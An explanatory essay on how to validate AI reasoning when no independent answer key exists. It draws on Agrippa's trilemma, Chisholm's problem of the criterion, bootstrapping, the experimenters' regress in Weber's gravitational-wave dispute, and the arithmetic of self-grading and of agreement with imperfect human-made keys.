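# How to validate AI reasoning when there is no independent standard of correctness

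## What it means to have no independent standard

Validation means gathering evidence that people can trust a system's answers or arguments for a stated purpose. Testers usually validate an artificial intelligence (AI) system with an exam. For a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions in writing, they ask hundreds or thousands of questions and compare its answers with answers they already have. The share of matches is the system's accuracy, which testers use as a guide to how well it will answer questions that people really need answered.

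An *answer key* is the list of answers a test counts as correct, whether or not they are right. *Ground truth* is what is actually correct. Machine-learning researchers often call the key itself "ground truth", which hides the possibility that it contains mistakes. Suppose 50 of a key's 1,000 answers are wrong. A system that gets every question right will score 95%, but one that makes exactly those 50 mistakes will score 100%, and the testers will prefer it.

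So a good test needs an *independent standard*, not just a trusted list. An independent standard is a way of telling right answers from wrong ones, and its errors do not share causes with the errors of the system under test. Such a standard can be useful even if it is quite inaccurate. If a clerk mismarks one answer in twenty for reasons unrelated to the system's errors, he will still catch most of the system's wrong answers, because his mistakes will mostly fall on other questions. But a far more knowledgeable marker who learned from the same faulty textbook as the system will accept wrong answers that repeat the textbook's errors.

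Independence comes in degrees. If a model works out an employee's tax, running the same model again provides little independence, because the two runs share nearly everything except chance. Another company's model differs more, though it may have learned from many of the same web pages. A human accountant differs more still, but she may misread an ambiguous rule the way accountants generally do, and the model may share that misreading because it learned the rule from what accountants wrote. Independence also depends on the type of error. A pocket calculator can reliably check the model's arithmetic but can't show whether the model started from the right salary. It is therefore usually better to ask a tester which errors their standard is independent of than whether they have an independent standard.

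### Four situations

People say that a task has no answer key when they mean rather different things.

Sometimes the correct answer can be known, but only late or at great expense. For example, a model might forecast whether a certain country will default on its debt before 2036. In 2036 anyone will be able to check the forecast without relying on the model. Until then, testers can only score the model on forecasts that have already come due and assume that its skill on those carries over to this one.

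Sometimes an answer is either right or wrong, but nobody can check which. Suppose a model produces a 600-page proof of a conjecture in algebra. Each step either follows from the earlier ones or does not, so the proof is already either valid or invalid. But the few specialists who might read it cannot follow the argument to the end, and waiting ten years will not help unless somebody finds a better way to read the proof.

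In hiring, the only record of the right answer is human judgement. A company that wants to know whether a model picks good applicants can only compare the model's choices with those its managers made in past years. The applicants they rejected never did the job, so nobody found out which rejections were mistakes. The evidence of how well the hired applicants did consists largely of managers' ratings. A model that copied the managers' prejudices exactly would therefore get a perfect score.

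For some questions, people dispute whether a correct answer exists at all. Suppose a doctor finds that her patient carries a serious inherited disease, and the patient forbids her to tell his sister, who may carry it too. People disagree about whether the doctor should tell the sister, and philosophers also disagree about whether that question has a correct answer. If it doesn't, a tester cannot even roughly estimate the model's accuracy on it, because accuracy is undefined without a correct answer. The tester would have to decide what else to look for in the model's reasoning.

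Many real tasks fall into more than one of these categories. A diagnosis may be checked against a biopsy for one patient but only against a second doctor's opinion for the next. A test that combines both kinds of case into one score mixes two different kinds of evidence.

### The trilemma of justification

Ancient philosophers had already described the general form of this problem. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, reports that the later Greek sceptics handed down five "modes", patterns of argument meant to bring a person to suspend judgement. Two of them, discrepancy and relativity, raise doubt by pointing out that people disagree and that things appear differently to different observers. The other three challenge any attempt to resolve that doubt by proof. Either each proof needs a further proof, without end, or the proof rests on an axiom that has been assumed but not established,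 or it relies on the very thing it was meant to prove. The encyclopedia entry *Agrippa (c. 50 BCE–c. 150 CE)*, on the sceptic behind these arguments, adds an ancient objection that people who lay down an axiom treat it as agreed when there is no such agreement. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the modern name, Agrippa's trilemma, for the choice between an endless regress, an ungrounded belief and a circle.

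The argument applies even to ordinary beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* uses the example of believing that the cat is on the mat. You believe this because you see the cat there, and because seeing that something is so implies that it is so. But these two reasons support the belief only if they have support themselves, and whatever supports them needs support too.

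The same thing happens to an exam for an AI system. The tester thinks that the model reasons well about contract law because its answers agree with the key, and trusts the key because three experienced lawyers wrote it. The tester trusts the lawyers because they passed their professional exams, which other lawyers marked. Eventually the tester will either assert without support that the profession is competent, argue in a circle that the lawyers' answers agree with those of the best models, or go on naming examiners of examiners without end.

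Most philosophers think at least one of the exits is better than it looks. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs, such as simple reports of experience, can be justified without support from other beliefs. Infinitists accept an endless chain of reasons. Coherentists replace the chain with a group of beliefs that support one another. Externalists judge a belief by whether it was formed in a way that makes it likely to be true, whatever the believer's reasons. A philosopher can also suspend judgement, as Sextus recommended, but that is a poor option for a hospital that must decide by Monday whether its staff may use the model.

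### The problem of the criterion

Sextus also described a tighter version of the circle, which the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm brought back into modern discussion. In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982) explains it with a pile of apples, an image he traces to Descartes. We can sort good apples from bad because we can recognise the bad ones by how they look, feel and taste. Sorting good beliefs from bad also requires a method, but methods can themselves be good or bad. To find out whether a method is good, we must check whether it picks out the good beliefs, and for that we must already know which beliefs are good.

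Chisholm puts this as two questions. What do we know? And how are we to decide, in any particular case, whether we know? He finds three ways to respond:

- *Methodists* start with a criterion and let it settle the cases. Chisholm's example is John Locke, who thought that a credible belief must bear certain relations to the believer's sensations; David Hume took over this standard and was ready to burn the books that failed it.
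- *Particularists* start with cases and work out criteria from them. Thomas Reid and G. E. Moore are his models. Moore held up his hand and said that he knew it was a hand, and that any theory which implied otherwise was the worse for it.
- *Sceptics* hold that neither question has an answer until the other has one, so that neither can ever have one.

Chisholm sides with the particularists. He objects that a methodist's criterion is both sweeping and arbitrary, since nothing has yet been said to support it. He adds that Hume's criterion rules out genuine knowledge along with false claims to it, since it implies that nobody knows that there are trees or houses. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* quotes his admission that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question". The article goes further than he did, arguing that the particularist's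 starting set of cases has no support at all, rather than just none that would persuade an opponent. The sceptic is no better off, having simply assumed that neither question can be answered on its own.

Both constructive answers have counterparts in AI testing. A methodist tester fixes a marking procedure, say that an answer counts as correct when two of three qualified engineers sign it, and accepts whatever the procedure yields. Chisholm's complaint then applies, because the tester has given no reason for requiring two of three or for choosing these engineers. A particularist tester keeps a stock of questions whose answers no sensible person disputes and judges every marking procedure by whether it gets those right. This seems the sounder way to begin, but undisputed questions tend to be easy, and a procedure that marks them perfectly may fail on hard ones. That weakness matters much more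 for AI than it did for Moore, because people want AI systems for the hard questions.

Testers can also adjust the scoring procedure and the set of cases in light of each other, correcting a procedure that gives absurd scores and dropping a case that no reasonable procedure fits. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Its merits depend on how far agreement between the procedure and the cases is evidence that they are correct.

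### Epistemic circularity and the fuel gauge

Thomas Reid compared using a method to establish its own reliability to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) named this fault and described it carefully, with sense perception as the example. The obvious way to show that perception is reliable is to check its record, but the checking itself relies on perception. Suppose you believed yesterday that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and there was one. Someone else believed there was a tree, and there was. If 97% of the beliefs in a large and careful sample of such cases were true, you would conclude that perception is reliable.

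But somebody had to look out of the window to establish that there was a goldfinch. A camera does not help, since somebody has to look at the photograph, or at the output of a second instrument that reads it. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to rely on perception in practice to be entitled to its premises. Relying on a method to show that the same method is reliable is *epistemic circularity*. The argument is not logically circular, because its premises are about goldfinches and trees and do not include the conclusion that perception is reliable. Alston calls a source of belief *basic* when every otherwise good argument for its reliability draws premises from that source, and he thinks it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic.

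Jonathan Vogel published a much homelier case in 2000, and it has become the standard one. Roxanne drives a car with a fuel gauge that is in fact reliable. She has never checked it and has no evidence about it either way. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out her reasoning roughly as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So on this occasion the reading matches the contents of the tank.
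4. (After many days of this, with different readings.) The reading has matched every time.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne gets premise 1 by looking at the dial, and her eyesight is good. She gets premise 2 by trusting the gauge. Line 3 follows from the two premises, line 4 adds up the results from each day, and line 5 is an ordinary generalisation from a long and perfect record. She has only read a dial many times, even though each step seems reasonable. Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping.

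Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, gives a parallel case in which a man tests his colour vision on cards that a friend holds up across the room. The first card looks red, so he concludes that it is red and that his colour vision worked. He does the same with every card and finds no errors. Cohen argues that this reasoning goes wrong before the last step, where the man generalises from a perfect record to reliability. Suppose an oracle tells him that if his colour vision ever works a certain number of times running, it is reliable. He can then deduce that it is reliable without generalising, and the procedure is as absurd as before. Titelbaum makes the same point with a gauge that Roxanne knows to be either always right or always wrong. By the same reasoning, she could conclude from a single reading that it is always right. More readings would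 therefore not have helped her, because the flaw does not depend on how many she takes.

Cohen observes that the man knows before the test begins that every card will count as a success. Titelbaum turns this into a definition. An investigation of a claim is *no-lose* for a person if she starts with no justification for the claim and knows in advance both that the investigation will not give her justification for denying it and that, if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for believing it. In his example, a king wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man, so he orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and otherwise to make up convincing ones. The king learns nothing from the stories, even if they are all true. Titelbaum concludes that a correct theory of justification will not allow no-lose investigations, except in a few odd cases, such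 as those involving memory loss.

Roxanne could check her gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. Titelbaum remarks that philosophers who demand an "independent" check like this say very little about what would make it independent. The definition above gives at least a partial answer. The dipstick does not share the gauge's wiring, so it will expose an electrical fault. But if Roxanne always parks on the same steep hill, the fuel may collect at one end of the tank and make both readings wrong.

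### A model that marks its own answers

Now put a language model in Roxanne's place. A company has 1,000 questions and no key. It has the model answer them, and then has the same model mark the answers, which the model does by working out each question again and comparing. Every answer passes. The company's reasoning goes like this:

1. To question 1 the model gave a certain answer.
2. The correct answer to question 1 is that answer (according to the model).
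3. So the model got question 1 right.
4. The same holds for all the other questions, so the model got 1,000 out of 1,000.
5. So the model's accuracy is perfect, or very near it.

Premise 2 plays the part of "the tank is full". To see how little the company has learned, take the extreme case, in which the model always reaches the same answer when it works a question again. Compare the hypothesis that the model is perfect with the hypothesis that it is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a result shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities that each gives to that result:

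odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result if perfect) / P(result if 70% accurate)

A perfect model that grades its own answers to 1,000 questions will mark them all correct with probability 1. So will a model that is right 70% of the time, because it repeats its roughly 300 mistakes when grading. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and full marks don't change the odds that a model is perfect rather than 70% accurate, even if the test has a million questions.

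Suppose instead that the answer key is correct and independent of the model, and that the model has the same chance of being right on each question, regardless of its other answers. A model that is right 99% of the time then has a 0.99^1,000 chance, or about 1 in 23,000, of answering all 1,000 questions correctly. A perfect score would therefore multiply the odds that the model is perfect rather than 99% accurate by about 23,000. Without an independent key, the same score would not be evidence of accuracy.

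Self-marking has a little value because real models do not always repeat their mistakes. Suppose that of the 1,000 answers, 750 are right, 50 are wrong through random slips, and 200 are wrong because of a misunderstanding that persists when the model marks its work. Suppose also that the second pass catches every slip and adds none of its own. The model will pass 950 answers, giving a reported accuracy of 95% when the true figure is 75%. If the company lets it correct the 50 slips and mark the work again, reported accuracy will rise to 100% and true accuracy to 80%. The answers improve, but the gap stays at 20 points because the model marks the 200 wrong answers with the same misunderstanding that produced them.

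Philosophers had noticed this division in the case of perception. Cohen grants that the man with the cards would get some warning if his colour vision were erratic, because the colours of things would seem to shift, but if red things always looked green to him, the test might not reveal the error. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports a similar point by Alvin Goldman. Randomly unreliable eyesight would produce many inconsistent beliefs, so its owner would stop trusting it, whereas systematically unreliable eyesight could keep its owner's trust indefinitely.

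### The reliabilist reply

Alston named the circle but did not think it fatal. His reason draws on reliabilism, which in its simplest form is the view that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable process. A working thermometer gives a nurse the right temperature whether or not she has ever seen a certificate for it. If perception is like that, a person can have justified beliefs about goldfinches before she has any view about whether perception is reliable. She can then use those beliefs as premises in the record argument and be justified in believing its conclusion. In practice she does take the conclusion for granted, but Alston sees no reason why she must have justified it first.

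He also argues against anyone who insists that she must. On that view, looking at a tree under normal conditions does not justify the belief in a tree unless one also has a justified belief that such conditions produce true beliefs. But if conditions never suffice on their own, this larger set of conditions does not suffice either. One would need a further justified belief that the larger set produces true beliefs, and so on forever. To avoid this regress, some conditions must justify a belief merely by holding, and there seems to be no reason why the original ones could not.

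Critics answer that this makes knowledge far too easy. Richard Fumerton took reliabilism's tolerance of such circles as a strong reason to reject all externalist views. Requiring us to know that a source is reliable before we learn anything from it would rule out these circles but bring back Chisholm's wheel, since we would need another source to find this out, and would first have to know that source was reliable. James Van Cleve concluded that any theory that rules out bootstrapping will end in scepticism. *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston*, a 2016 memorial collection, describes Alston's own position as "surprisingly divided" because he held that circular arguments can justify, but also that they cannot supply something desirable.

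Anyone choosing an AI system needs to know whether it is actually reliable. In a 1993 passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston calls the reliabilist result "a stone instead of bread". The result is that if perception is reliable, a record compiled by perception will show that it is, but the same is true of gazing into a crystal ball. People ask about reliability to separate the sources they can reasonably trust from the ones they cannot, and a statement that is true of every source does not help them do that.

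Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models that advise on drug interactions. Each model answers the same 1,000 questions, grades its own answers, and reports a perfect score. The models give incompatible answers to 300 of the questions. At most one answer to each of those can be right, so the models have made at least 300 mistakes between them, and at least one model has made 150 or more. If only the first model is reliable, reliabilism implies that a doctor who believes its grades is justified and a doctor who believes the second model's grades is not. This may well be correct as an account of justification, but it doesn't help the hospital choose, because the two models report identical scores. The hospital needs a test whose result would have been different if the other model had been the reliable one.

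Alston's 1986 paper describes the same limit. Alston grants that an epistemically circular argument cannot, at least in practice, rationally persuade someone who does not already trust the source, since that person will not accept the premises. This is a small concession for perception, which hardly anyone seriously doubts. But a tester examines a model because its reliability is an open question. If she also has a positive reason to suspect the model, that suspicion extends to the marks it gives, so those marks cannot remove it.

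Alston's later, practical defence of trusting our senses does not carry over to AI models either. He argued that we have no alternative to relying on the ways of forming beliefs that are firmly rooted in our lives, which we could give up only with extreme difficulty, if at all. The hospital could easily stop using either model. Language models are also not basic sources in Alston's sense for most of what they now do, because people can check a quotation against the book or run a program to see whether it crashes. A model comes close to being basic only on questions that people cannot answer without relying on that model, or on judges who would be wrong for the same reasons. Whether the long proof that its readers cannot follow is correct may be such a question. How many others there are depends on what else people can find to check against, and on whether they can tell that a check works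 before they know what result it should give.

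## The experimenters' regress

Scientists sometimes have to judge an instrument before anybody knows what it should show. Harry Collins, a British sociologist who spent 45 years among the physicists who look for gravitational waves, argued that this puts them in a circle, which he called the *experimenters' regress*. They need to know the right result to tell whether the instrument is good, but they need a good instrument to find the right result. The physicists he studied were better placed than Roxanne with her fuel gauge, because rival laboratories had their own instruments and good reason to look for one another's mistakes.

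### Collins's argument

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe early attempts to build a gas laser called the TEA laser. Many scientists who worked from circuit diagrams put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made one lead too long, and the laser did not work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, often without knowing why that mattered. Their knowledge was *tacit*, meaning that nobody had put it into words, but scientists could easily agree on which lasers worked.

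Suppose instead that scientists disagree about whether there is anything to detect. The argument of Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, then runs roughly as follows:

1. Experiments take skill, and nobody can write all of it down. Two people can follow the same published instructions and only one of them do the experiment properly.
2. Scientists therefore usually judge whether somebody did an experiment properly by whether it gave the right result.
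3. When they disagree about whether a phenomenon exists, they do not yet know which result is right.
4. So they need a good experiment to find the right result, and they need the right result to find out which experiments were good.
5. No formal criterion that is independent of the result tells them whether an apparatus works.
6. Such disputes do end, so something other than a formal criterion must end them.

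The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) reports that, for Collins, negotiation within the scientific community breaks the circle. Careers, social and intellectual interests, and the expected usefulness of a result for later work influence that negotiation. The argument depends mostly on premise 5, because the first four premises show only that scientists normally use the result as their test, and another kind of test would let them escape the circle.

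### Joseph Weber's bars

Collins's main case concerns gravitational waves, ripples in space and time that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. A passing wave should make a heavy metal bar ring very faintly. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland built bars weighing a ton and a half to detect these waves. Heat also makes a bar vibrate, so he compared two bars a long way apart and counted the moments when both moved more than a set threshold. To estimate how many of these coincidences happened by chance, his group shifted one bar's record in time relative to the other's and counted again. If there were clearly more coincidences without the shift, something had probably shaken both bars at once.

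Weber reported such an excess in 1969. According to *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin, 2010), Weber's detection rate was about 1,000 times what physicists expected from relativity. Other groups still took the claim seriously enough to build their own detectors, and six experiments found nothing.

Weber did not accept that these experiments refuted him. In December 1974 he answered a critic, Richard Garwin of IBM, in an exchange of letters in Physics Today titled *Detection of gravity waves challenged*. He wrote that Garwin's bar had a tenth of the mass of his own smallest working detector, and that IBM's two bars seemed to be the least sensitive of nine installations. He added that a Munich–Frascati group using bars like his had seen a significant number of coincidences. Weber concluded from the negative results that his critics had poor detectors, while the critics concluded that there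 was nothing to detect.

The two sides also disagreed about how to analyse the data. Weber preferred a nonlinear algorithm and most of his critics a linear one. He admitted that the linear method was better at finding the short pulses that most physicists expected, yet for long periods only the nonlinear method showed an excess in his data. He concluded that the pulses must be longer than people thought. This illustrates premise 4, since Weber revised his idea of the waves to fit what his apparatus found. But others could check the revision. Ronald Drever looked for long pulses and found none, and critics who ran Weber's preferred algorithm on their own data still found no effect.

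### The calibration pulses

The critics also tested their detectors on a substitute signal by injecting pulses of known energy into their bars, and they detected the pulses. Neither they nor Weber could detect such pulses with Weber's method of analysis. Most people would think this settles which method to trust.

Collins thinks it need not have done. The pulses were electrostatic, so using them to test a gravitational-wave detector assumes that an electric force affects the bar as a gravitational wave would. Weber accepted the calibration, but Collins believes he could have defended his case for longer if he had refused. Weber could even have rejected tests in which a rotating mass pulls on the bar by gravity, because the pull of a nearby object is not a wave.

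Weber had the beginnings of such a defence in 1970, when he suggested that a gravitational wave might release energy already stored in the metal, making the bar much more sensitive than calculations implied. Franklin describes two tests of this idea by Drever's group. For two months they injected pulses too small to detect, to see whether the bar would amplify them, and it never did. They then sent in trains of five equal pulses. If the first pulse had used up the stored energy, the later ones should have come out weaker, but they did not. Both tests used injected pulses, so a determined defender could have replied that only a real gravitational wave releases the energy.

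Boyd (2021) argues in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* that calibration need not be circular, because it uses a signal other than the one the experiment is meant to detect. Calibration relies on earlier procedures, which rely on others in turn, but physicists cut this regress short by adopting assumptions tentatively and revising them if later results go against them. This seems right, though it doesn't guarantee that any particular substitute signal is a good one. Still, someone who rejects the pulses as a substitute for a wave has to explain what difference between a push and a wave would make a detector register one and miss the other, and each explanation is a new claim about physics that others can test.

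### Franklin's reply

By 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected Weber's claim. Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, says that the negative results were ambiguous, because a physicist who found nothing might have lacked skill. In his account the dispute closed when physicists began to say plainly in print that these results counted against Weber. Garwin did so first, which seems to have prompted others. The dispute never closed for Weber and his supporters.

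The philosopher and historian of physics Allan Franklin disagrees. In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), a reprint of a 1994 article, he answers *Changing Order* directly and holds that the community rejected Weber for good reasons, several of which are in Garwin's letter.

The first was a programming error, which David Douglass of the University of Rochester had found. The Maryland program divided the data into records of 1,000 bins of a tenth of a second each. If one bar crossed the threshold in the first or last bin of a record, the program wrongly paired that event with the next one in the other bar and counted a coincidence. This error had created nearly all the "real" coincidences on a tape Douglass had of four days of Weber's published data.

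Weber's group also made a timing error. Weber had announced at meetings a 2.6-standard-deviation excess of simultaneous events between a Maryland bar and Douglass's bar in Rochester. His group had assumed that both bars' clocks kept the same time, but one was on Eastern Daylight Time and the other on Greenwich Mean Time, so the events they had counted as simultaneous were four hours apart.

Garwin also suspected that the Maryland group had chosen its data selectively. His colleague James Levine showed that selection alone could produce a large excess of coincidences. He had a computer generate two streams of random numbers and divided them into 40 segments. For each segment he tried three thresholds on each stream, nine combinations in all, and kept the combination that gave the most coincidences at zero delay. He got 258 more coincidences than the 1,811 expected by chance, an excess of about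 six standard deviations.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that choosing the best of nine combinations raises the count in each segment by one standard deviation. Over 40 equal segments, the total rises by 40 times that amount. Random fluctuations partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √40, or about 6.3, times that of a single segment. The excess is therefore 40/6.3, or about 6.3 standard deviations of the total. Picking thresholds this way comes close to Titelbaum's no-lose investigation, because anyone who does it can be nearly certain of an excess before looking at the data. Levine's exercise does not prove that Weber's group did this, and Weber denied it.

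None of these objections depends on whether gravitational waves exist. Physicists have since recorded gravitational waves with far more sensitive instruments, but the program was still wrong and the clocks were still set to different times. So premise 5 is too strong if it means that scientists can judge an apparatus only by its result, because they can find some faults by reading the code. But reading the code cannot show that no faults remain, or that a detector that found nothing would have registered a wave.

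Weber answered this too, writing that he had never relied entirely on the computer analysis of one series of tapes, and that the corrected tape gave eight events a day, in line with his published figures. Two other laboratories, he said, had made larger errors than his when they analysed the same tape.

Franklin's wider claim is that physicists have a stock of strategies for defending a result, and that these, rather than negotiation, explain why they trust it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, including two from the philosopher Ian Hacking:

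- Intervene and look for the predicted change. Somebody who stains a cell should see its colour change under the microscope.
- Confirm the result with a different kind of instrument, which is unlikely to produce the same false image.
- Calibrate the apparatus on something known. A new spectrometer should reproduce the known lines of hydrogen.
- Check for artefacts that ought to be there. If the sample is dissolved in oil, the spectrum of the oil should appear as well.
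- Eliminate other explanations. Scientists who reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings first ruled out lightning, dust and faulty telemetry.
- Use the pattern in the results. A bad telescope might show Galileo spurious spots of light near Jupiter, but hardly spots that eclipse one another and obey Kepler's third law.
- Explain the result with a theory that has independent support. Two experiments put the mass of the W particle at about 81 and 80 GeV/c², and theory had predicted 82.
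- Use an apparatus whose own theory has strong support, such as an electron microscope.
- Argue from statistics. Particle physicists raised their informal standard for a new particle from three standard deviations to four, because with so many graphs a year some would reach three by chance.

Weber's critics used several of these. They calibrated their bars, tried both algorithms, and exchanged data and programs to check one another's analysis. The exchange could expose an error that only one group had made, but not a mistaken assumption about metal bars that every group had learned from the same theory.

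Franklin says that physicists made a reasoned judgement. He does not claim that these strategies guarantee a correct result, or that physicists applied a rule for how many errors discredit an experiment. In his 1994 reply, Collins says that Franklin seems to read him as arguing that Weber's critics behaved irrationally and that replication is impossible. Collins says he argues neither. The two are therefore closer than their titles suggest, since both accept that no formula settled the dispute. Franklin thinks the physicists' reasons were good enough to settle it, while Collins thinks those reasons left room for Weber to continue, so something else must explain why the dispute ended.

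Events after 1975 partly support each of them. In 1976 Weber's group published results for a whole range of thresholds, with excesses from 2.1 to more than 4 standard deviations, to answer the charge of selection. Franklin reports that nobody tried to refute this, because Weber had lost all credibility on the subject. Physicists may have been right to work on other things, but leaving an argument unanswered does not show that it is wrong. Anyone who later cites the consensus as evidence should know which arguments it rests on.

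Godin and Gingras (2002), in *The experimenters' regress*, say that the debate repeats the ancient one about scepticism. Sextus Empiricus had already complained that people judge the senses by the intellect and the intellect by the senses. Godin and Gingras propose the answer of the mitigated sceptics, who gave up certainty but still thought that some claims have better support than others. On this view, consensus comes from argument. This weakens the contrast between social agreement and evidence, since scientists who persuade their colleagues by showing them a faulty line of code are using evidence to reach agreement. According to the abstract of his reply on PhilArchive, Collins found the comparison with Sextus "delicious". The abstract also addresses their charge that the regress would be redundant if people were less concerned with "frightening philosophers".

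### Two regresses for AI decisions

In *Golem.AI*, Blunt (2025) finds two versions of Collins's circle in AI systems that make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or how long a prison sentence should be.

In the first, developers train a system on past human decisions and then test whether it predicts other past human decisions. If it does, they say it works. A system that copies the prejudices in the record therefore scores perfectly, as with the company that judges a model by its managers' past hiring. Blunt adds that the system will then repeat those prejudices on a larger scale, without anyone questioning them. He calls this a simplified form of the regress. Strictly, the tester is assuming that the past decisions were right more than reasoning in a circle, since nobody argues that the managers were right because the model agrees with them.

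That makes the regress easier to escape, and several of Franklin's strategies help. Suppose a bank's model agrees with its loan officers 95% of the time. The bank can calibrate the model on borrowers who received loans, because it knows which of them repaid. But it has no such record for the applicants it refused, so it must ask whether the two groups are similar enough, as Collins asked whether electrostatic pulses were enough like gravitational waves. The bank could intervene by lending to 100 randomly chosen applicants whom the officers would have refused. If 85 of them repay, compared with 90% of the applicants whom the officers approved, the officers have been turning away many good borrowers, and so has the model that copies them.

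Independent confirmation is less useful, since a second model trained on the same decisions is hardly independent. Checking for known artefacts can confirm that the model is a faithful copy and also give the bank a reason not to use it. This happens if the bank knows that its officers used to mark down applicants from one district and finds that the model does too.

Blunt's second version is harder. Developers may want a system that decides better than people do. They can't show that it does by comparing its decisions with human ones, because they expect the two to differ, and for many decisions there is nothing else to compare with. One suggestion is to train the system on people who decide slowly and carefully, and then run it at speed. Blunt replies that this leads back to the first regress, because nobody has a standard that shows the careful people decide better, and careful thought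 may sometimes override a sound intuition.

Blunt applies this to hiring, lending, sentencing and medical treatment, which is too broad. Doctors can compare two treatments by how many patients survive, and a bank can count defaults. Survival isn't all that matters in medicine, but it can be checked without relying on the doctor's or the model's judgment. Blunt allows for this when he limits the claim to cases where even long follow-up would not reveal the fact of the matter.

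Sentencing comes closer to the case he has in mind. Most of Franklin's strategies assume that an instrument measures something that exists whether or not anyone measures it, and the right sentence for a burglary may not exist in that way. To calibrate a sentencing model, a tester would need crimes whose proper sentence nobody disputes, and those are the easy cases. The search for errors does carry over. If the model gave a man five extra years because it read his brother's criminal record, the sentence is wrong by anyone's standard. A tester can use such errors to show that one system makes fewer plain mistakes than another, but not to rank two systems that differ only in how they weigh mercy against deterrence.

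Blunt proposes to escape the regress socially, through continuing public scrutiny, democratic oversight, and an open admission that such systems embody contestable values. This suits disagreements about mercy, where citizens have a claim to be heard whatever the experts think, but it would be a poor way to find out whether borrowers repay. Weber's case suggests that scrutiny helps most when outsiders have access to the details, because Douglass found the programming error in a tape that he was able to examine himself.

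### What experts do not write down

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) draws on the same fieldwork to argue that human intelligence belongs to societies rather than individuals. People acquire it by living in groups, first in the family, then at school, and later in specialist trades. A language model learns from text without that upbringing, and its developers try to correct its behaviour afterwards. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it credited him with six books. One had the wrong title and date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered titles of books by other people. He allows that later systems might acquire some equivalent of early upbringing.

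Physicists use such knowledge when they decide what to ignore. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard kind of detector. One of them called it professionally done, but they recognised it as fringe science and did not pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the style was wrong. Collins and Thorne argue that people learn such judgements mostly by talking to other specialists, and that language models have no access to those conversations. If they are right, a tester who compiles an answer key from published papers will leave out the same knowledge that the model lacks, and the model's answers may match the key perfectly.

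An insider can sometimes expose gaps in a model's understanding. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, asked a panel of models to write up the discovery of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses orbiting a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two of the responses mentioned that a neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None mentioned that the LIGO observatory could not detect such a pair, because the frequency of its gravitational waves would be too low. Yet physicists mostly gave an unmodified ChatGPT 5.1 between 7 and 9 out of 10 on ordinary questions about gravitational waves. These marks are themselves judgements, and on one question about another physical constant, one expert gave the answer 6 out of 10 and the other gave it 10.

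A follow-up in 2026 by Collins, Thorne and two colleagues sorts the failures of language models into 13 kinds. Three concern a model's inability to assess its own knowledge, four concern its dealings with people, and six are technical mistakes. Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) describes two of the ideas behind it. People acquire a "classroom sensibility", a sense of when evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty. Models have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis. Testers can use such a list to decide where to look, but not to determine how often a new model fails in each way.

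Newer systems create a difficulty for these claims. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car rather than a goat. The host opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better to switch. In 2023 ChatGPT still recommended switching when the doors were made of glass and the contestant could see behind them. About a year later it answered correctly. Collins and Thorne attribute the change either to online discussion of the puzzle or to developers adding the answer by hand. In April 2025 they tried a new version, in which survivors of an apocalypse play the game, and all 20 models recommended switching. They also gave it to 14 people and kept the answers of ten, all of whom considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car.

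Most of those models are no longer current, so the result is weak evidence about today's systems. Collins and Thorne expected models to pass within a year or two, once people had written about the puzzle. But if failure is taken to show that models lack understanding, and later success to show that they have read the answer, no retest on this puzzle can count against the theory. One of Collins and Thorne's own trials fits the theory badly. Collins kept the doors opaque and had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled this perfectly. Collins and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". A fairer test would give each new model fresh, unpublished problems.

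It would also need an agreed answer. The question never says what the contestant wants. If the contestant wants the car, switching is correct, as one of the ten people said. Collins and Thorne count the models' answer as a failure because people who share a certain background see the joke, so the standard in their test is again what a group of people would say.

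## Answer keys made by people

Collins and Thorne marked the models' answers to their apocalypse puzzle against what a group of people would say. Most tests of AI systems depend on people in a similar way, so a score measures how often a system agrees with the people who mark it. Working out how often the system is right takes further assumptions.

### What a score measures

Suppose that every question has a yes-or-no answer, that the system is right with probability a, and that the key is right with probability h. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so knowing whether the key is right on a question tells you nothing about whether the system is. They agree when both are right, which has probability ah. They also agree when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. So:

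measured agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

A system that is 95% accurate scores 86% against an answer key that is 90% accurate (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86). Out of 1,000 answers, 140 don't match the key, and 95 of those are right. A second system that gives the same answers as the key, including its mistakes, scores 100% but is right only 90% of the time.

If the system's errors are independent of the key's, even a perfect system scores only h in the long run, where h is the fraction of the key's answers that are correct. If a system scores clearly higher than h, either the key is more accurate than the tester thought or the system shares the key's mistakes.

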